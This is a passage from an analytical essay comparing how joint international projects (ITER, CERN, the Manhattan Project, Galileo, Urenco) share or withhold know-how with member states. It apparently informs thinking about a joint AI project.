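The jacketing lines are the clearest example of duplication. The members built five, each 800 to 1,000 metres long, in China, Italy, Japan, Russia and the United States, and four of them were used only for ITER. Fewer might have been enough, since the Italian line handled Korea's conductor as well as Europe's. Cold Facts reported that the Italian line also produced the last length of toroidal field conductor in December 2016, using American cable and steel tubes made in Japan.

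Dividing manufacture among the members also weakens the ITER Organization. Varandas points out that it is responsible for the machine but has very little control over the tenders, while the agencies control the money. A delay at one agency holds up the others. Each time a new member joined, the existing ones had to renegotiate all the packages of work. He suggests that future projects should pay cash for the core of the machine, take only the auxiliary systems in kind, and have a single member make each component. This would probably be cheaper, but most of the new technology is in the core, so the members would give up the experience they most wanted.

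Critics object most to Europe and Korea sharing the manufacture of the vacuum vessel. Akko Maas, ITER's knowledge management officer, told Åberg that any safety expert would advise against splitting the work between manufacturers, because the vessel is the machine's first safety barrier.

Engineers lowered the vessel's first complete segment into place in May 2022, then decided that it would be too difficult to weld to its neighbours because its edges were the wrong shape, and had to take it out for a long repair (Abreu and Pitts, 2026, *Status of ITER*). The segment must have been Korean, because the first European one reached the site only in October 2024. The fault therefore did not come from a mismatch between Korean and European segments, and would have been there even if Korea had made all nine.

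The in-kind system may still have contributed to the fault. Varandas reports that agencies sometimes had to invite bids before the specifications were complete, as with the vacuum vessel. The central team was late with its drawings. A central buyer with late drawings would have had the same problem, but could have corrected the contract directly instead of going through two agencies.

Other causes of the delays had little to do with how the members divided the work. In 2044, under the project's current schedule (the 2024 baseline), ITER should produce ten times as much fusion power as it takes to heat the plasma. Abreu and Pitts attribute the delays to the pandemic, technical problems with parts that nobody had made before, and nuclear licensing. These causes are real, though Abreu and Pitts work for ITER and would be unlikely to blame its members in a public lecture. A central buyer would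 also have faced the pandemic and the nuclear regulator, and could have missed the chlorine residues that corroded the cooling pipes.

The rise in cost also has mixed causes. The estimate of Europe's contribution to construction rose from 2.7 billion euros in 2001 to 5.9 billion in 2008. Varandas says this happened because the calculation moved to 2008 prices, raw materials had become more expensive, and quotes from industry replaced researchers' estimates. Varandas also cites a 30 per cent rise in the ITER Organization's own costs, caused by extra staff, forgotten items, spare parts and the growing number of members. Of these causes, only the growing number of members is obviously linked to sharing the work. Nobody can say exactly how much the in-kind system has added to the cost because, as Varandas notes, the agencies do not publish what their parts cost.

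Outside assessments have also blamed management. *Under new leadership, the long hunt for emission-free fusion energy rumbles on* (Irfan, 2015) reported projected costs of more than 20 billion dollars and years of delay from mismanagement. According to Åberg, the decentralised organisation was a main subject of a 2015 assessment that almost ended the project. The complaints about management and decentralisation overlap, since a director who cannot choose suppliers or move money between agencies will find it hard to manage well.

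ITER's experience with the magnets suggests that some jobs are easier to divide than others. Six agencies and eight wire suppliers worked on the toroidal field conductor, which made it one of the most divided packages in the project. Vostner and colleagues found that the strand was ready when the original schedule required it, and all the toroidal field coils, including a spare, had reached the site by December 2023. Any strand that passes the tests can go into a cable without having to line up with another supplier's, whereas segments of the vessel have to meet along edges several metres long. Good organisation also helped, since suppliers needed clearance at several points in production before they could continue. ITER reported that the hardest part was getting six agencies to adopt the same quality programme.

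ITER's managers defend the in-kind system mainly by arguing that ITER would not exist without it. Gyung-Su Lee, then ITER's deputy director-general, told Åberg that neither choice was very good, "but the worst is not doing it". Nobody knows whether the members would have agreed to central purchasing, but in 1989 only Europe was willing to consider it, which is some evidence for Lee's view.

### Russia after 2022

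Members that build one machine together come to depend on each other's parts. The European Union has imposed broad sanctions on Russia since the 2022 invasion of Ukraine, but Russia still supplies ITER with equipment. Euronews' *The Russian exception* (2026) calls Europe's continued reliance on Russian expertise and technology a dilemma for Brussels. Russia's contribution includes switching equipment for the magnets' power supply, one of the poloidal field coils, the upper ports of the vacuum vessel, and gyrotrons, which heat the plasma with powerful electromagnetic waves. An ITER spokesperson pointed out that the poloidal field coils come from Europe, Russia and China and have to work as one system, according to Digi24. In June 2026 ITER also signed an agreement with Russia's Kurchatov Institute on research, training and the exchange of scientific information.

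Critics see the know-how that attracts countries to ITER as a reason to end Russia's membership. In *Немирный атом* (2026), an article on why sanctions often fail in the nuclear field, Olena Lapenko of the Ukrainian think tank DiXi Group argues that ITER gives Russia access to advanced technology, some of it with possible military uses. She rejects the claim that the rules make it impossible to limit cooperation, and cites CERN's freeze on cooperation with Russian state institutions as proof that political will matters more. But Russia was only an observer at CERN, whereas it is a full member of ITER and the other members have no power to expel it.

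Three members of the European Parliament asked the Commission in 2025 whether it planned to phase out Europe's dependence on Russia in ITER. The energy commissioner, Dan Jørgensen, replied that only Russia could end its own membership. One of the three, Andrea Wechsler, wants a security review and a plan to prevent new dependencies.

Russia and the other members depend on each other. If Russia left, the other members would have to replace any parts it had not yet delivered, and Russia would lose its claim to later inventions. But the other members need Russian hardware less with every delivery. The Russian coil, for example, is already at the site. By the time research begins in 2034, most of the parts should be in place, and the other members will mainly need people from Russia who know how to run and repair them.

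## CERN's duty to publish, and what is left for members to gain

ITER attracts members partly by giving them know-how that outsiders do not get. CERN has to publish its results, yet states still join it. If contracts, votes and jobs can attract members in place of exclusive knowledge, secrecy might harm a joint AI project less than ITER's example suggests. But CERN's duty to publish covers less than its reputation for openness suggests, and firms in its member states gain know-how from it that never appears in a journal.

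### What the duty covers

One sentence in Article II of CERN's Convention bars CERN from military work and requires its experimental and theoretical findings to be "published or otherwise made generally available". The members have since amended the Convention, but they left this sentence unchanged from the original 1953 text.

Each promise makes the other easier to keep. A laboratory that did some weapons research would have to withhold part of its results, and a defence ministry would have little use for a laboratory that published everything. The founders also confined CERN to "pure scientific and fundamental" research on high-energy particles, which had little obvious military use, so states gave up no great advantage by agreeing to publish it.

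CERN's founders were reacting to the secrecy that surrounded atomic research after the war. From 1946, American law restricted what the United States could tell even the allies that had helped it build the bomb, and European physicists wanted a large laboratory where they could work in the open. Scientists elsewhere were also distancing themselves from military work, and in 1950 Japan's Science Council vowed never to do research for war purposes (Altmann, Amaldi and colleagues, 2025, *Science for Peace and the need for Civil Clauses at universities*). A joint AI project could not separate civilian from military research so easily, because a hospital and an army can use the same model.

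The Convention sets no deadline for publication and does not require the results to be free to read, so publishing in an expensive journal would satisfy it. Article II does not mention inventions, patents, software or engineering drawings. It is more naturally read as covering physics, though one could argue that a new magnet design is a result of experimental work. CERN has no duty to publish a supplier's manufacturing process, because that is not CERN's work.

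Some of the physics is not strictly CERN's work either. According to Bastianin and Del Bo (2019), in *Procurement in Big Science Centres*, the experiments at the Large Hadron Collider (LHC) are separate collaborations of institutes that raise their own funding, and CERN is only one member of each. These collaborations also publish, but probably as much by scientific custom as because of the Convention.

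CERN has gone further than the Convention requires. Since 2014 an international consortium based at CERN has paid publishers to make most papers in particle physics free to read. The LHC experiments also release data to the public, usually several years after collecting them. In 2011 CERN wrote an open licence that lets anyone build and modify hardware from the published designs, and in 2022 it adopted an open science policy.

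The most valuable thing CERN has given away is the World Wide Web software, which it put in the public domain in 1993. Companies in the United States, which has never been a member of CERN, built many of the largest businesses on it. CERN's members had paid for the work but got the same right to use it as everyone else.

CERN patents some inventions and licenses them commercially, but this is not its usual approach. Castelnovo, Florio and colleagues explain in *The economic impact of technological procurement for large-scale research infrastructures* that organisations like CERN tend not to patent their discoveries, even when doing so would be profitable. They add that CERN lets suppliers patent anything new they develop for its orders. A supplier can then keep the commercial rights to itself, even if CERN paid for part of the research, whereas ITER's members would have a claim to a licence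 for such an invention.

### What a member gets that a reader does not

CERN's results are a public good, so a physicist in New Zealand can read the paper announcing the Higgs boson as easily as a physicist in Germany can.

Scientists can also work at CERN without their country being a member, as Chile's universities found before Chile joined. Bastianin and Del Bo cite a 2018 count of more than 17,500 people from about 1,500 institutes around the world, when CERN had 22 member states. An institute from a non-member country can join one of the experiments, usually under a cooperation agreement between its country and CERN. Its scientists then help to build and run the detector and can analyse the data before the public release. This head start is very valuable to a research group, but governments do not have to become members to secure it for their scientists.

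What membership adds is mostly influence, jobs and business:

| | Member state | Associate member | Other state with a cooperation agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Published results | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Work on the experiments | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Council | Seat and vote | Seat without a vote | No seat |
| Staff posts | Yes | Fixed-term posts, in Chile's case | As a rule, no |
| Contracts for its firms | Yes, with help if they win too few | Yes, up to a ceiling | Rarely |

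A member's vote on the CERN Council matters most when CERN chooses its next machine. Under CERN's Convention, the Council sets the laboratory's scientific policy and approves its programmes, and it needs the votes of two-thirds of all members to appoint a Director-General. A non-member's physicists may spend their careers on an accelerator their government had no say in choosing. But one member among two dozen can decide little alone, and a small state may gain more from good arguments on a scientific committee than from its vote.

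Members pay only for the programmes they choose to join, and can generally vote only on those, but each must join at least one of the basic programmes. A member loses its vote altogether if its arrears exceed two years' contributions, unless the Council makes an exception.

Engineers who take staff posts can learn things that are not in published papers. Under the Convention, staff may not take instructions from any government, and members may not try to influence them. A government therefore cannot use its nationals on the staff as a channel for information, as it might use an official on secondment. It gains their skill only if they come home or stay in touch with laboratories in their home country.

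### Who gets the contracts

CERN buys most of what it needs with its members' money, whereas ITER's members build the parts themselves. Florio, Giffoni and colleagues write in *Big science, learning, and innovation* that CERN's tenders are in principle open only to firms in member states, with a few exceptions. Castelnovo and colleagues found that the LHC's suppliers came from 35 countries, including China, Japan and the United States, but that European firms won more than 99 per cent of the orders by value.

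Competition among the members' firms does not guarantee each member a fair share of contracts. In 1993, after strong political pressure, CERN adopted rules to spread them more evenly. It calculates a return coefficient for each member by dividing the member's share of contract value over the previous four years by its share of budget payments. A member that pays 5 per cent of the budget and wins 4 per cent of the contracts by value has a coefficient of 0.8.

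CERN's *Member States' Industrial Returns and Statuses* classes a member as "poorly balanced" for supplies (goods) if its coefficient is below 1. For services, CERN's threshold was 0.40 last winter. Supplies count for the country where a firm makes them or carries out the last major step in production, so a company cannot improve its country's record by importing finished parts and reselling them.

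CERN has several ways to help poorly balanced members. It can invite bids only from their firms, or divide a contract so that one of them gets part of it. It can also use alignment. Suppose a firm in a well-balanced state makes the lowest bid, one million francs, and a firm in a poorly balanced state bids 1.15 million. Because the second bid is within 20 per cent of the first, CERN can offer the second firm the contract if it lowers its price to one million. CERN pays no more than the lowest bid, but the firm that made that bid loses the work. CERN (2024) also proposes listing the 12 members with the lowest coefficients each year and reserving some tenders for them.

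These rules are looser than those of the European Space Agency, which aims to give each member contracts worth as much as it paid in. At CERN, a state with a coefficient of 1 can still get back less than it paid in, because the coefficient compares shares and CERN also pays for salaries and electricity. According to CERN's procurement report for 2025, it met its target for industrial return that year because only two members had averaged less than 0.4 over four years. Under this target, a member could win less than half its proportional share of the contracts without counting as a failure.

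Associate members also have a ceiling on their contracts. An associate that reaches its ceiling can receive no further orders, and CERN (2024) recorded that Pakistan and Ukraine had reached theirs. Chile's right to bid, gained this year, is therefore worth less than a full member's.

Firms in CERN's host countries, France and Switzerland, do best at winning its orders. Bastianin and Del Bo studied 541 firms that had registered for LHC work between 1997 and 2007, of which 285 won at least one order. Of the successful firms, 47 per cent were in France or Switzerland, compared with only 16 per cent of the others. In the researchers' statistical model, a high-tech firm had an 82 per cent chance of winning an order if it was in a host country and 49 per cent if it was elsewhere. Being in a poorly balanced state added only about four percentage points, an estimate too imprecise to rule out no effect.

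The model does not include the prices that firms bid, so favouritism need not explain the hosts' advantage. A local firm has lower transport costs, its staff probably speak French, and CERN's engineers can easily visit its workshop. Bastianin and Del Bo cite figures published in 1992 that already show the advantage, with Switzerland paying 4 per cent of the budget and its firms winning 24 per cent of the orders. The advantage gives Switzerland and France a strong reason to host the laboratory, but it does little to explain why Finland or Portugal pays to belong.

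The sums are also modest for a state. Between 1995 and 2015, CERN placed orders worth about 3 billion euros with some 4,200 suppliers, according to Florio and colleagues. Divided equally among roughly twenty members, that is about 7 million euros a year each. Few governments would join an international organisation for that much business unless they expected their firms to learn from it.

### What suppliers learn

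*Technology Transfer and Technological Learning through CERN's procurement activity* (Bianchi-Streit, 2004), a presentation to visitors at CERN, reports that every franc research organisations spend on high-tech supplies generates 3 to 3.5 francs. In one of the early studies behind this range, 160 of CERN's suppliers were interviewed and estimated their additional revenue and cost savings. The figure overstates what the suppliers gained, even if they remembered correctly, because it counts additional revenue without subtracting the extra wages and materials needed to earn it.

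In a later survey that measured learning more directly, Autio, Bianchi-Streit and Hameri contacted 629 technology-intensive firms that had supplied CERN between 1997 and 2001, and received 178 answers from 154 of them. CERN Courier's *Can companies benefit from Big Science?* (2003) reports that 44 per cent of respondents had learned a significant amount about technology from their contract, and 38 per cent had developed new products as a direct result. Nearly all valued CERN as a reference to show other customers.

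The survey estimated that all 629 firms together developed about 500 new products and won 1,900 new customers. This assumes that the three-quarters of firms that did not reply did as well as those that did, but firms with a success to report were probably more willing to reply. The 629 were also a selected group. They made up less than a tenth of CERN's 6,806 suppliers in those years but received more than half of the money.

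In 2017 Florio and colleagues surveyed a broader group, including firms that sold CERN standard products. They wrote to about 2,500 suppliers, and 669 replied, again roughly a quarter. Of these, 55 per cent said working for CERN had improved their technical know-how, and 282 firms, or 42 per cent, had developed new products. But only 18 per cent reported higher sales to other customers and 12 per cent higher overall profits, while 7 per cent had lost some money. Only 22 firms had obtained a patent or other intellectual property, so CERN's willingness to let suppliers patent their inventions seems to matter to few of them.

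Firms thus seem more likely to learn from CERN than to make money from what they learn. They may have overstated how much they learned, since suppliers hoping for another order have a reason to praise their customer. The same bias may affect CERN's own survey, in which 98 per cent of suppliers said they would recommend it as a client (CERN, 2025).

Both surveys suggest that a supplier learns more when it works closely with CERN. In the 2003 survey, firms benefited more if they trusted CERN's staff, had access to their contacts and met them often. Florio and colleagues found that orders improved a supplier's performance much more when it cooperated closely with CERN than when it only delivered to a specification. One in five firms had frequent and intense contact with CERN's staff, and 43 per cent had access to its laboratories.

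Part of this link may reflect the difficulty of the work, since the firms that CERN gives the hardest jobs need a lot of help and would learn more than others even if the meetings taught them little. But a firm can also learn from a standard order if the contact is close. Florio and colleagues cite a contract with ABB that led to no significant new products but left the company with considerable know-how. If close contact does cause learning, the members' industries would gain less from a project that gave contractors only the specification for their own part.

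Castelnovo and colleagues avoided the problems of surveys by using company accounts. CERN gave them its list of 1,296 LHC suppliers with at least one order above 10,000 francs, and they found usable accounts for 365. They compared each firm's figures before and after its first order, using accounts from 1991 to 2014. Because firms won their first orders in different years, they could also compare firms that already had an order with those still waiting for one. They controlled for each firm's size and for growth and inflation in its country.

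After their first order from CERN, firms on average filed more patents and had higher profits and higher sales per employee. They also held more intangible assets per employee, which the authors used as a rough measure of research spending. These assets rose only at firms whose first order was for high-tech goods. The authors conclude that the high-tech firms had learned something, because if suppliers gained only from CERN's reputation, firms that sold it standard cable should have benefited too.

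The evidence for that conclusion is uneven. Operating profits clearly rose at high-tech suppliers but not at the others. The estimated gain in profit margins was larger at the other suppliers, at 1.3 percentage points against 0.6, but that estimate was too imprecise to rule out zero effect. The number of patents rose in both groups in the simpler version of the analysis, although 69 per cent of the suppliers for which patent data were available filed none during the period.

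The estimated gains in revenue are too large to take literally. In one version of the model, a firm's revenue grew by 31 million euros a year more after its first order than before. But the median firm's revenue was about 11 million euros, and the average order in the 2017 survey was worth 63,000 euros. A few very large companies probably account for most of the effect, so the study is weak evidence of how much a typical supplier gained.

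A further difficulty is that CERN chooses strong firms. The model allows for lasting differences between firms, such as consistently good management, but not for changes already under way. A company that had just decided to spend more on research might have been more likely to bid for a difficult contract, and would have grown even without it. Every firm in the sample eventually won an order, so there were no similar firms without orders to compare them with. The 256 unsuccessful firms in Bastianin and Del Bo's data might have made such a comparison possible.

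The sample also leaves out Swiss firms, which made up 30 per cent of the suppliers, because they do not have to publish their accounts. More than half of the firms it includes are French. It omits companies that went bankrupt, and some suppliers may have failed because CERN's demands were too much for them.

High-tech suppliers probably learn from CERN, since two surveys and the company accounts all support this despite their different weaknesses. Nobody has shown how much this learning is worth to a member state, or that any state joined because of it. But it does give CERN's members some knowledge that outsiders don't get. CERN publishes the physics, while much of the skill of making the magnets stays with the firms that made them, nearly all of which are in Europe.

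This know-how is spread less evenly among CERN's members than among ITER's. ITER divides the manufacturing among its members, so each is guaranteed some experience of building the machine, while a CERN member gains such experience only if one of its firms wins a demanding contract. In return, CERN avoids much of the duplication that makes ITER expensive. Neither CERN nor the other members get an automatic right to what the winning firm has learned.

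### What Russia lost

The end of CERN's cooperation with Russia shows what a project that publishes its papers openly can still take away from a country. Russia was an observer with a cooperation agreement dating from 1993, and its institutes took part in the experiments.

On 8 March 2022, two weeks after the invasion of Ukraine, CERN suspended Russia's observer status. It also stopped exchanging money, materials and staff with Russia and Belarus, according to World Nuclear News' *CERN's decision to end cooperation with Russian scientists criticised by Moscow*. In spring 2023 the experiment collaborations decided to leave the names of Russian institutes off their author lists, according to Physics Today (2024). In December 2023 the Council voted not to renew the cooperation agreement, and all relations with Russian institutions were due to end on 30 November 2024, according to CERN.

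The decision affected about 500 scientists linked to Russian institutes, according to Dawn's *500 scientists to be impacted if Europe lab cuts Russia ties* (2024). They can still read every paper and download any data the experiments make public. But their institutes no longer have a place in the experiments, so the scientists cannot work on the detectors, analyse new data before its public release or help decide what to measure next. Leaving the institutes off the author lists also denied them some credit for work they had already done.

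If only the published results mattered, Russia would have lost almost nothing and had little reason to object. The Russian government criticised the decision, although governments also protest against sanctions for reasons of prestige. Altmann and colleagues, who oppose the exclusion, describe deep frustration among the scientists and warn that some may turn to military research. They also report that many would refuse to return even if CERN lifted the sanctions, but give no numbers.

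CERN also lost resources, knowledge and know-how through the exclusion, according to Altmann and colleagues. It kept one important link, to the Joint Institute for Nuclear Research in Dubna, near Moscow. The institute is an international organisation with its own members, so CERN could treat it differently from Russia's national laboratories. The cooperation continues under restrictions, and Physics Today described this exception as a focus of both hope and controversy.

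Russia's case shows that taking part in the work has value apart from the results. CERN could withdraw that benefit at the end of a five-year agreement, but the Russian engineers and physicists who had worked on its experiments for up to three decades took their skills home. The case cannot show what a full member would lose, because Russia had no vote and its firms had no claim to a share of the contracts.

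## What states did when a joint project shared or withheld its know-how

A state's decisions are usually better evidence of why it joins a project than its ministers' speeches. Several states have had to decide whether to join, or stay in, a project that either shared its know-how with members or withheld it. For each state, it helps to know what knowledge the project promised, what it withheld, what the state did next, and what else could explain its choice. Those other explanations deserve as much attention as the knowledge, because governments seldom act for a single reason.

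### Britain and Switzerland choose differently about ITER

Britain and Switzerland took part in ITER through Europe's membership but lost their places after 2020. Both later had the chance to return. Britain declined in September 2023, and Switzerland rejoined on 1 January 2026.

European countries take part in ITER through Euratom, the European Atomic Energy Community, rather than as members in their own right. Fusion for Energy manages Euratom's contribution. A country outside the EU can associate itself with Euratom's fusion research. The ITER Agreement then applies to that country too, according to the preamble of the European Union (2025) agreement with Switzerland. The country's laboratories should therefore get the same free research licence as those in France or Germany.

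Britain left both the EU and Euratom on 31 January 2020. The trade agreement of December 2020 came with a joint declaration that Britain "shall participate as a member" of Fusion for Energy, as ITER reported. But a dispute over Northern Ireland held up the arrangement until 2023, according to Nuclear Engineering International. In the meantime, British firms could not bid for ITER contracts. In *Government commits nearly half a billion pounds for UK research*, the UK government blamed the EU for refusing to finalise British access and offered researchers £484 million to cover the gap.

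When it settled with the EU, Britain rejoined the bloc's main research programme, Horizon Europe, and its Earth observation programme, Copernicus, but declined Euratom and therefore full membership of ITER, which would have given it access to the project's know-how. In Science|Business' *UK mulls associate membership of ITER fusion project after ditching full participation* (2023), Greg De Temmerman, who used to coordinate ITER's science, explained that full members get their licence by default, while countries with a looser cooperation agreement negotiate for intellectual property project by project and have no vote.

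The UK government explained the decision in *UK joins Horizon Europe under a new bespoke deal* (2023) by saying that the British fusion sector preferred a national programme. The energy department also cited the delays and the direction of the European programmes. The European Commission said Britain had concluded that its industry's long absence from ITER "cannot be reversed". Nick Walkden of the Fusion Industry Association, which represents private fusion companies, told Science|Business that many valuable contracts had been awarded while British firms were locked out. If they had been able to bid, he said, the decision "might have been very different".

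Walkden's members stood to gain from the decision. According to the UK government's *Towards fusion energy 2023* (2023), the national programme was worth up to £650 million, taken from money set aside for Euratom, and the government expected to spend more than half of it in the private sector. Still, his account fits what ITER's members learned from making the parts. By 2023 the project had already placed most of its component contracts, so Britain would have received the documents if it had rejoined, but its firms would have had little left to build.

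Another possible reason is that members have to share as well as receive. The same strategy aimed to cut the cost of British fusion through international collaboration "while protecting UK intellectual property and competitive advantage". But ITER's rules would have covered only inventions that British firms made in their ITER work, so this is unlikely to have decided the matter.

Britain still wanted ITER's knowledge. Sir Ian Chapman, then head of the UK Atomic Energy Authority, welcomed the decision but said there was "a huge amount that we would benefit from being in ITER", according to ITER (2023). British officials looked at a cooperation agreement like Australia's. The EU refused and insisted on Euratom membership, according to illuminem's short summary of a Financial Times report. Bloomberg's *World’s Biggest Nuclear-Fusion Project Plans to Reset Without UK* reported in May 2024 that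 efforts to find a compromise had stalled.

The refusal makes sense if the EU sees ITER's know-how as a club good, since other countries might have asked for the same deal. The Council of the European Union's *Council and Commission Statement* (2023) also expressed regret over Britain's decision and announced that the EU would consider Britain's willingness to join Euratom and ITER when assessing British participation in future programmes.

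Europe is still open to British participation. A Commission official called "emphatically" for Britain to return from 2028, according to World Nuclear News' *As JET's vital role celebrated ... could UK rejoin Euratom in 2028?*, and Evroux (2026), in *Research and innovation*, notes that the proposed Euratom programme for 2028 to 2032 includes a legal basis for association. Meanwhile, Britain has become more committed to its own fusion programme. The Department for Energy Security and Net Zero's *A New Energy Revolution* (2026) promises more than £2.5 billion over five years, about half of it for a prototype power plant in Nottinghamshire, and names Canada, Germany, Japan and the United States as partners. In June, slides from Fusion CDT (2026), a British doctoral training centre, still described the country as "open to collaboration with EU and ITER", much the same phrase as in 2023.

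Switzerland belonged to Fusion for Energy from 2007 until 2021, when its negotiations with the EU stopped. It rejoined through an agreement signed on 10 November 2025. E2's *Switzerland is back playing a full role in European fusion energy research* (2026), an article in a Swiss government publication, says that as a result Swiss citizens can work for Fusion for Energy, Swiss companies can bid for contracts, and the country has a seat on the governing board. ITER (2025) adds that Swiss citizens can again apply for posts at ITER itself. As part of the Swiss case for returning, E2's *The power of multilateral research* says that projects like ITER spread new knowledge and skills among their members, and gives the superconducting cables as an example.

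It is hard to read much into this because Switzerland's decision covered more than ITER. The same agreement let Swiss scientists back into Horizon Europe, and Switzerland's Federal Office of Public Health describes it as one part of a wider package with the EU. The Swiss government might have accepted ITER mainly to get its universities back into Horizon. It may have been free to refuse ITER, since Britain had joined Horizon without it two years earlier, but nobody seems to have pressed for that.

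Swiss firms had by then missed five years of contracts, more than British firms had when their government gave up, so a long absence cannot fully explain Britain's choice. The two countries differed more in what they could do without ITER. Britain had hosted JET, Europe's largest fusion experiment, for four decades, and had private fusion companies and its own power plant project. Switzerland, with nine million people, would struggle to pay for anything similar. Both countries could have had the same licence, but it seems to have been worth more to Switzerland because it had fewer alternatives.

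### Britain and the American atomic bomb

In the summer of 1941 Britain was ahead of the United States in working out how to build an atomic bomb. A committee of British scientists, code-named MAUD, concluded that a bomb was feasible, and British officials passed its findings to Washington. In October President Roosevelt suggested that the two countries coordinate their work or even do it jointly. The British, who had the lead and doubted American security, responded coolly. By July 1942 the Americans were moving so fast that Sir John Anderson, the minister responsible, warned Churchill that Britain's early work was "a dwindling asset" and recommended a merger, which the Americans now needed less.

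In January 1943 the United States restricted its exchange of information with Britain. James Conant, one of the scientists in charge of the American effort, wrote in a memorandum that Britain would receive information only if it could use it in the current war. Since Britain was not building a bomb itself, it would learn nothing more about the bomb's design or the electromagnetic method of enriching uranium. American officials pointed out that their country was doing roughly nine-tenths of the work, and some suspected that Britain wanted the knowledge for its industry after the war.

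British ministers then asked what their own programme would require. They learned that Britain could not build the plants without damaging the rest of its war effort, and probably could not finish them before the war ended. A joint British and Canadian laboratory in Montreal made little progress because it depended on American materials and information. Churchill complained to Roosevelt for months, and on 19 August 1943 the two signed the Quebec Agreement.

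The agreement restored the exchange, though not equally for everyone. It set up a Combined Policy Committee of three Americans, two Britons and a Canadian. The members and their immediate technical advisers would share information about every part of the project. Researchers working on the same part would exchange information fully. For the large production plants, the committee would approve special arrangements for sharing wherever these helped to finish the project sooner. The British government was therefore entitled to an overview that most scientists on the project never got. In return, Britain let the American president decide what industrial and commercial benefits it would get after the war.

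Britain gave up the idea of a separate wartime programme and sent many of its best physicists to America. About two dozen went to Los Alamos, the laboratory that designed the bomb, and others worked on enrichment. None worked at Hanford, where the Americans produced plutonium.

Of all the cases, these eight months come closest to an experiment, because the governments, the war and the aim stayed the same while the rule on sharing changed and then changed back. Britain explored going alone when the Americans stopped sharing, and committed its people when they agreed to share again. But the restriction did not make Britain leave, because it had no alternative until the war was over. It spent those months mostly trying to get back in.

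The second restriction came after the war. Roosevelt and Churchill had agreed in September 1944 to continue full collaboration after Japan's defeat, but Roosevelt died the following April and his officials could not find the American copy of the agreement. Many in Congress knew nothing of the wartime promises. The Atomic Energy Act, which President Truman signed on 1 August 1946, prohibited officials from passing restricted atomic information to any foreign country and made no exception for Britain. A spy case had strengthened the argument for secrecy. In May 1946 a London court had convicted Alan Nunn May, a British physicist from the Montreal laboratory, of giving secrets to the Soviet Union.

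In January 1947 a small group of British ministers decided to build an atomic bomb, and Britain tested it on 3 October 1952. William Penney, who led the bomb's design, had worked at Los Alamos and knew the American design well. But nobody from Britain had worked at Hanford, so the engineers producing plutonium had to work out much more for themselves.

The dates make it doubtful that the Atomic Energy Act caused the British bomb. The British government announced an atomic research establishment in October 1945, and ministers approved a reactor to make plutonium that December, eight months before Truman signed the Act. Margaret Gowing, the official historian of the British programme, traced the decision to a broad assumption that a great power had to have such a weapon. On her account, Britain would very likely have built a bomb even if the Americans had kept their promises.

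Britain might have built a different programme, though. In 1949 the British and American governments discussed combining their work, with the Americans making most of the bombs. The talks collapsed early in 1950, after the British arrested Klaus Fuchs, a physicist who had gone to Los Alamos with the British mission and passed secrets from there to Moscow. The two countries resumed full exchange on weapons only with an agreement of July 1958, by which time Britain had its own hydrogen bomb. A separate programme can thus help a state rejoin a partnership as well as leave one, because it gives an excluded state something to trade.

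### China and Galileo

The EU wanted its own satellite navigation system, Galileo, partly to avoid depending on the American GPS. On 30 October 2003 China became the first country outside Europe to sign up. It promised 200 million euros towards a system then expected to cost a little over 3 billion.

The agreement gave China a part in Galileo's research, manufacturing and civilian applications, and China soon afterwards got a place in the body that managed the system's development. The agreement did not give China access to the Public Regulated Service or the security technology behind it. This service is an encrypted signal for governments that is harder to jam or fake than the public signal. Armies are among the users with most to gain from such a signal, and the EU still had an arms embargo on China. China therefore knew from the start that it was paying for a system whose most protected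 service it could not use.

China's position then got worse. The EU closed the joint management body at the end of 2006, and the agency that replaced it did not include China. In 2007 the plan to finance Galileo largely with private money failed, the EU took over the funding, and Chinese firms had little chance of winning contracts for the satellites themselves.

Meanwhile China developed its own system, BeiDou, and in April 2007 launched the first satellite of a new generation meant to compete with GPS and Galileo. BeiDou offered a regional service from the end of 2012 and became global in 2020. Some of its planned signals overlapped with the frequencies of Galileo's protected service. This led to a long dispute, in which China had the advantage of more satellites in orbit.

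As with the British bomb, China was evidently preparing a system of its own before the EU took away its place in Galileo, so the exclusion came too late to be the cause. China had started BeiDou in 1994 and launched two experimental satellites in 2000, three years before it joined Galileo. According to a 2016 Chinese government white paper, work on the second generation began in 2004, when relations over Galileo were still good.

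Access to the protected signal would probably not have changed this, because Europe would still have controlled the satellites and the encryption keys and could have cut China off in a crisis. European governments had refused to rely on GPS for much the same reason. More plausibly, China joined to learn and had less reason to stay as Europe closed off the sensitive parts of the work. Reuters reported in 2013 that Chinese engineers had benefited from the cooperation, and that China had bought atomic clocks from a Swiss company that also supplied Galileo. If so, the partial sharing may have helped BeiDou, though how much is unknown.

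Exclusion does not always lead a state to build a rival, as Britain's case shows. In 2018 the EU told Britain that it would lose access to Galileo's most secure work after Brexit. The British government set aside £92 million to plan a national system, which was estimated to cost several billion pounds to build, and cancelled the plan in September 2020. Britain had helped to build Galileo and had enough engineers, but unlike China, it could rely on the United States, its ally, for a military signal.

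### Urenco and A. Q. Khan

Less than 1 per cent of natural uranium is the type that splits easily. Most power reactors need fuel with a few per cent, and bombs need far more. A gas centrifuge separates the types by spinning uranium gas very fast, so that the heavier atoms move outwards. The same machines can make fuel or bomb material, so a state that masters the centrifuge has most of what it needs to make either.

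Britain, West Germany and the Netherlands were each developing centrifuges when they signed the Treaty of Almelo on 4 March 1970. They agreed to pool the technology and enrich uranium together through a joint company, Urenco. The treaty lets the three share classified information with each other, requires them to protect it under common rules, and puts a joint committee of the governments in charge of any transfer to outsiders. The members thus shared a technology at least as dangerous as anything at ITER while restricting outsiders' access to it.

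All three states have stayed in the partnership for over half a century, through the sale of power companies, Germany's decision to abandon nuclear power, and several attempts by the owners to sell their shares. Know-how is only one possible reason. Each country wanted a fuel supply that did not depend on the United States, which dominated the Western market in 1970, and Urenco later became profitable. Leaving would also be complicated, because the three governments would have to agree on who kept which secrets. But it is hard to imagine Germany, for example, bringing its centrifuge into the partnership in return for enriched uranium alone.

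Abdul Qadeer Khan, a Pakistani metallurgist, had access to a German centrifuge design because Germany shared it with the Netherlands. In 1972 he started work at FDO, an engineering firm in Amsterdam that worked for Urenco's Dutch partner. In the autumn of 1974 he spent about two weeks at the plant in Almelo, helping to translate documents on the German centrifuge into Dutch. At the end of 1975 he left for Pakistan with designs and the names of suppliers. There he led the enrichment programme that produced material for Pakistan's bombs, and his network later sold centrifuge technology to Iran, Libya and North Korea.

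Khan's case is a strong argument for secrecy, but mainly within the workforce. He worked for a subcontractor and was not supposed to have unrestricted access to the plant. A stricter need-to-know rule for employees could have kept the German documents from him without keeping them from the Dutch government. Such a rule would have been harder to apply to Fuchs, because his job required much of the information he betrayed.

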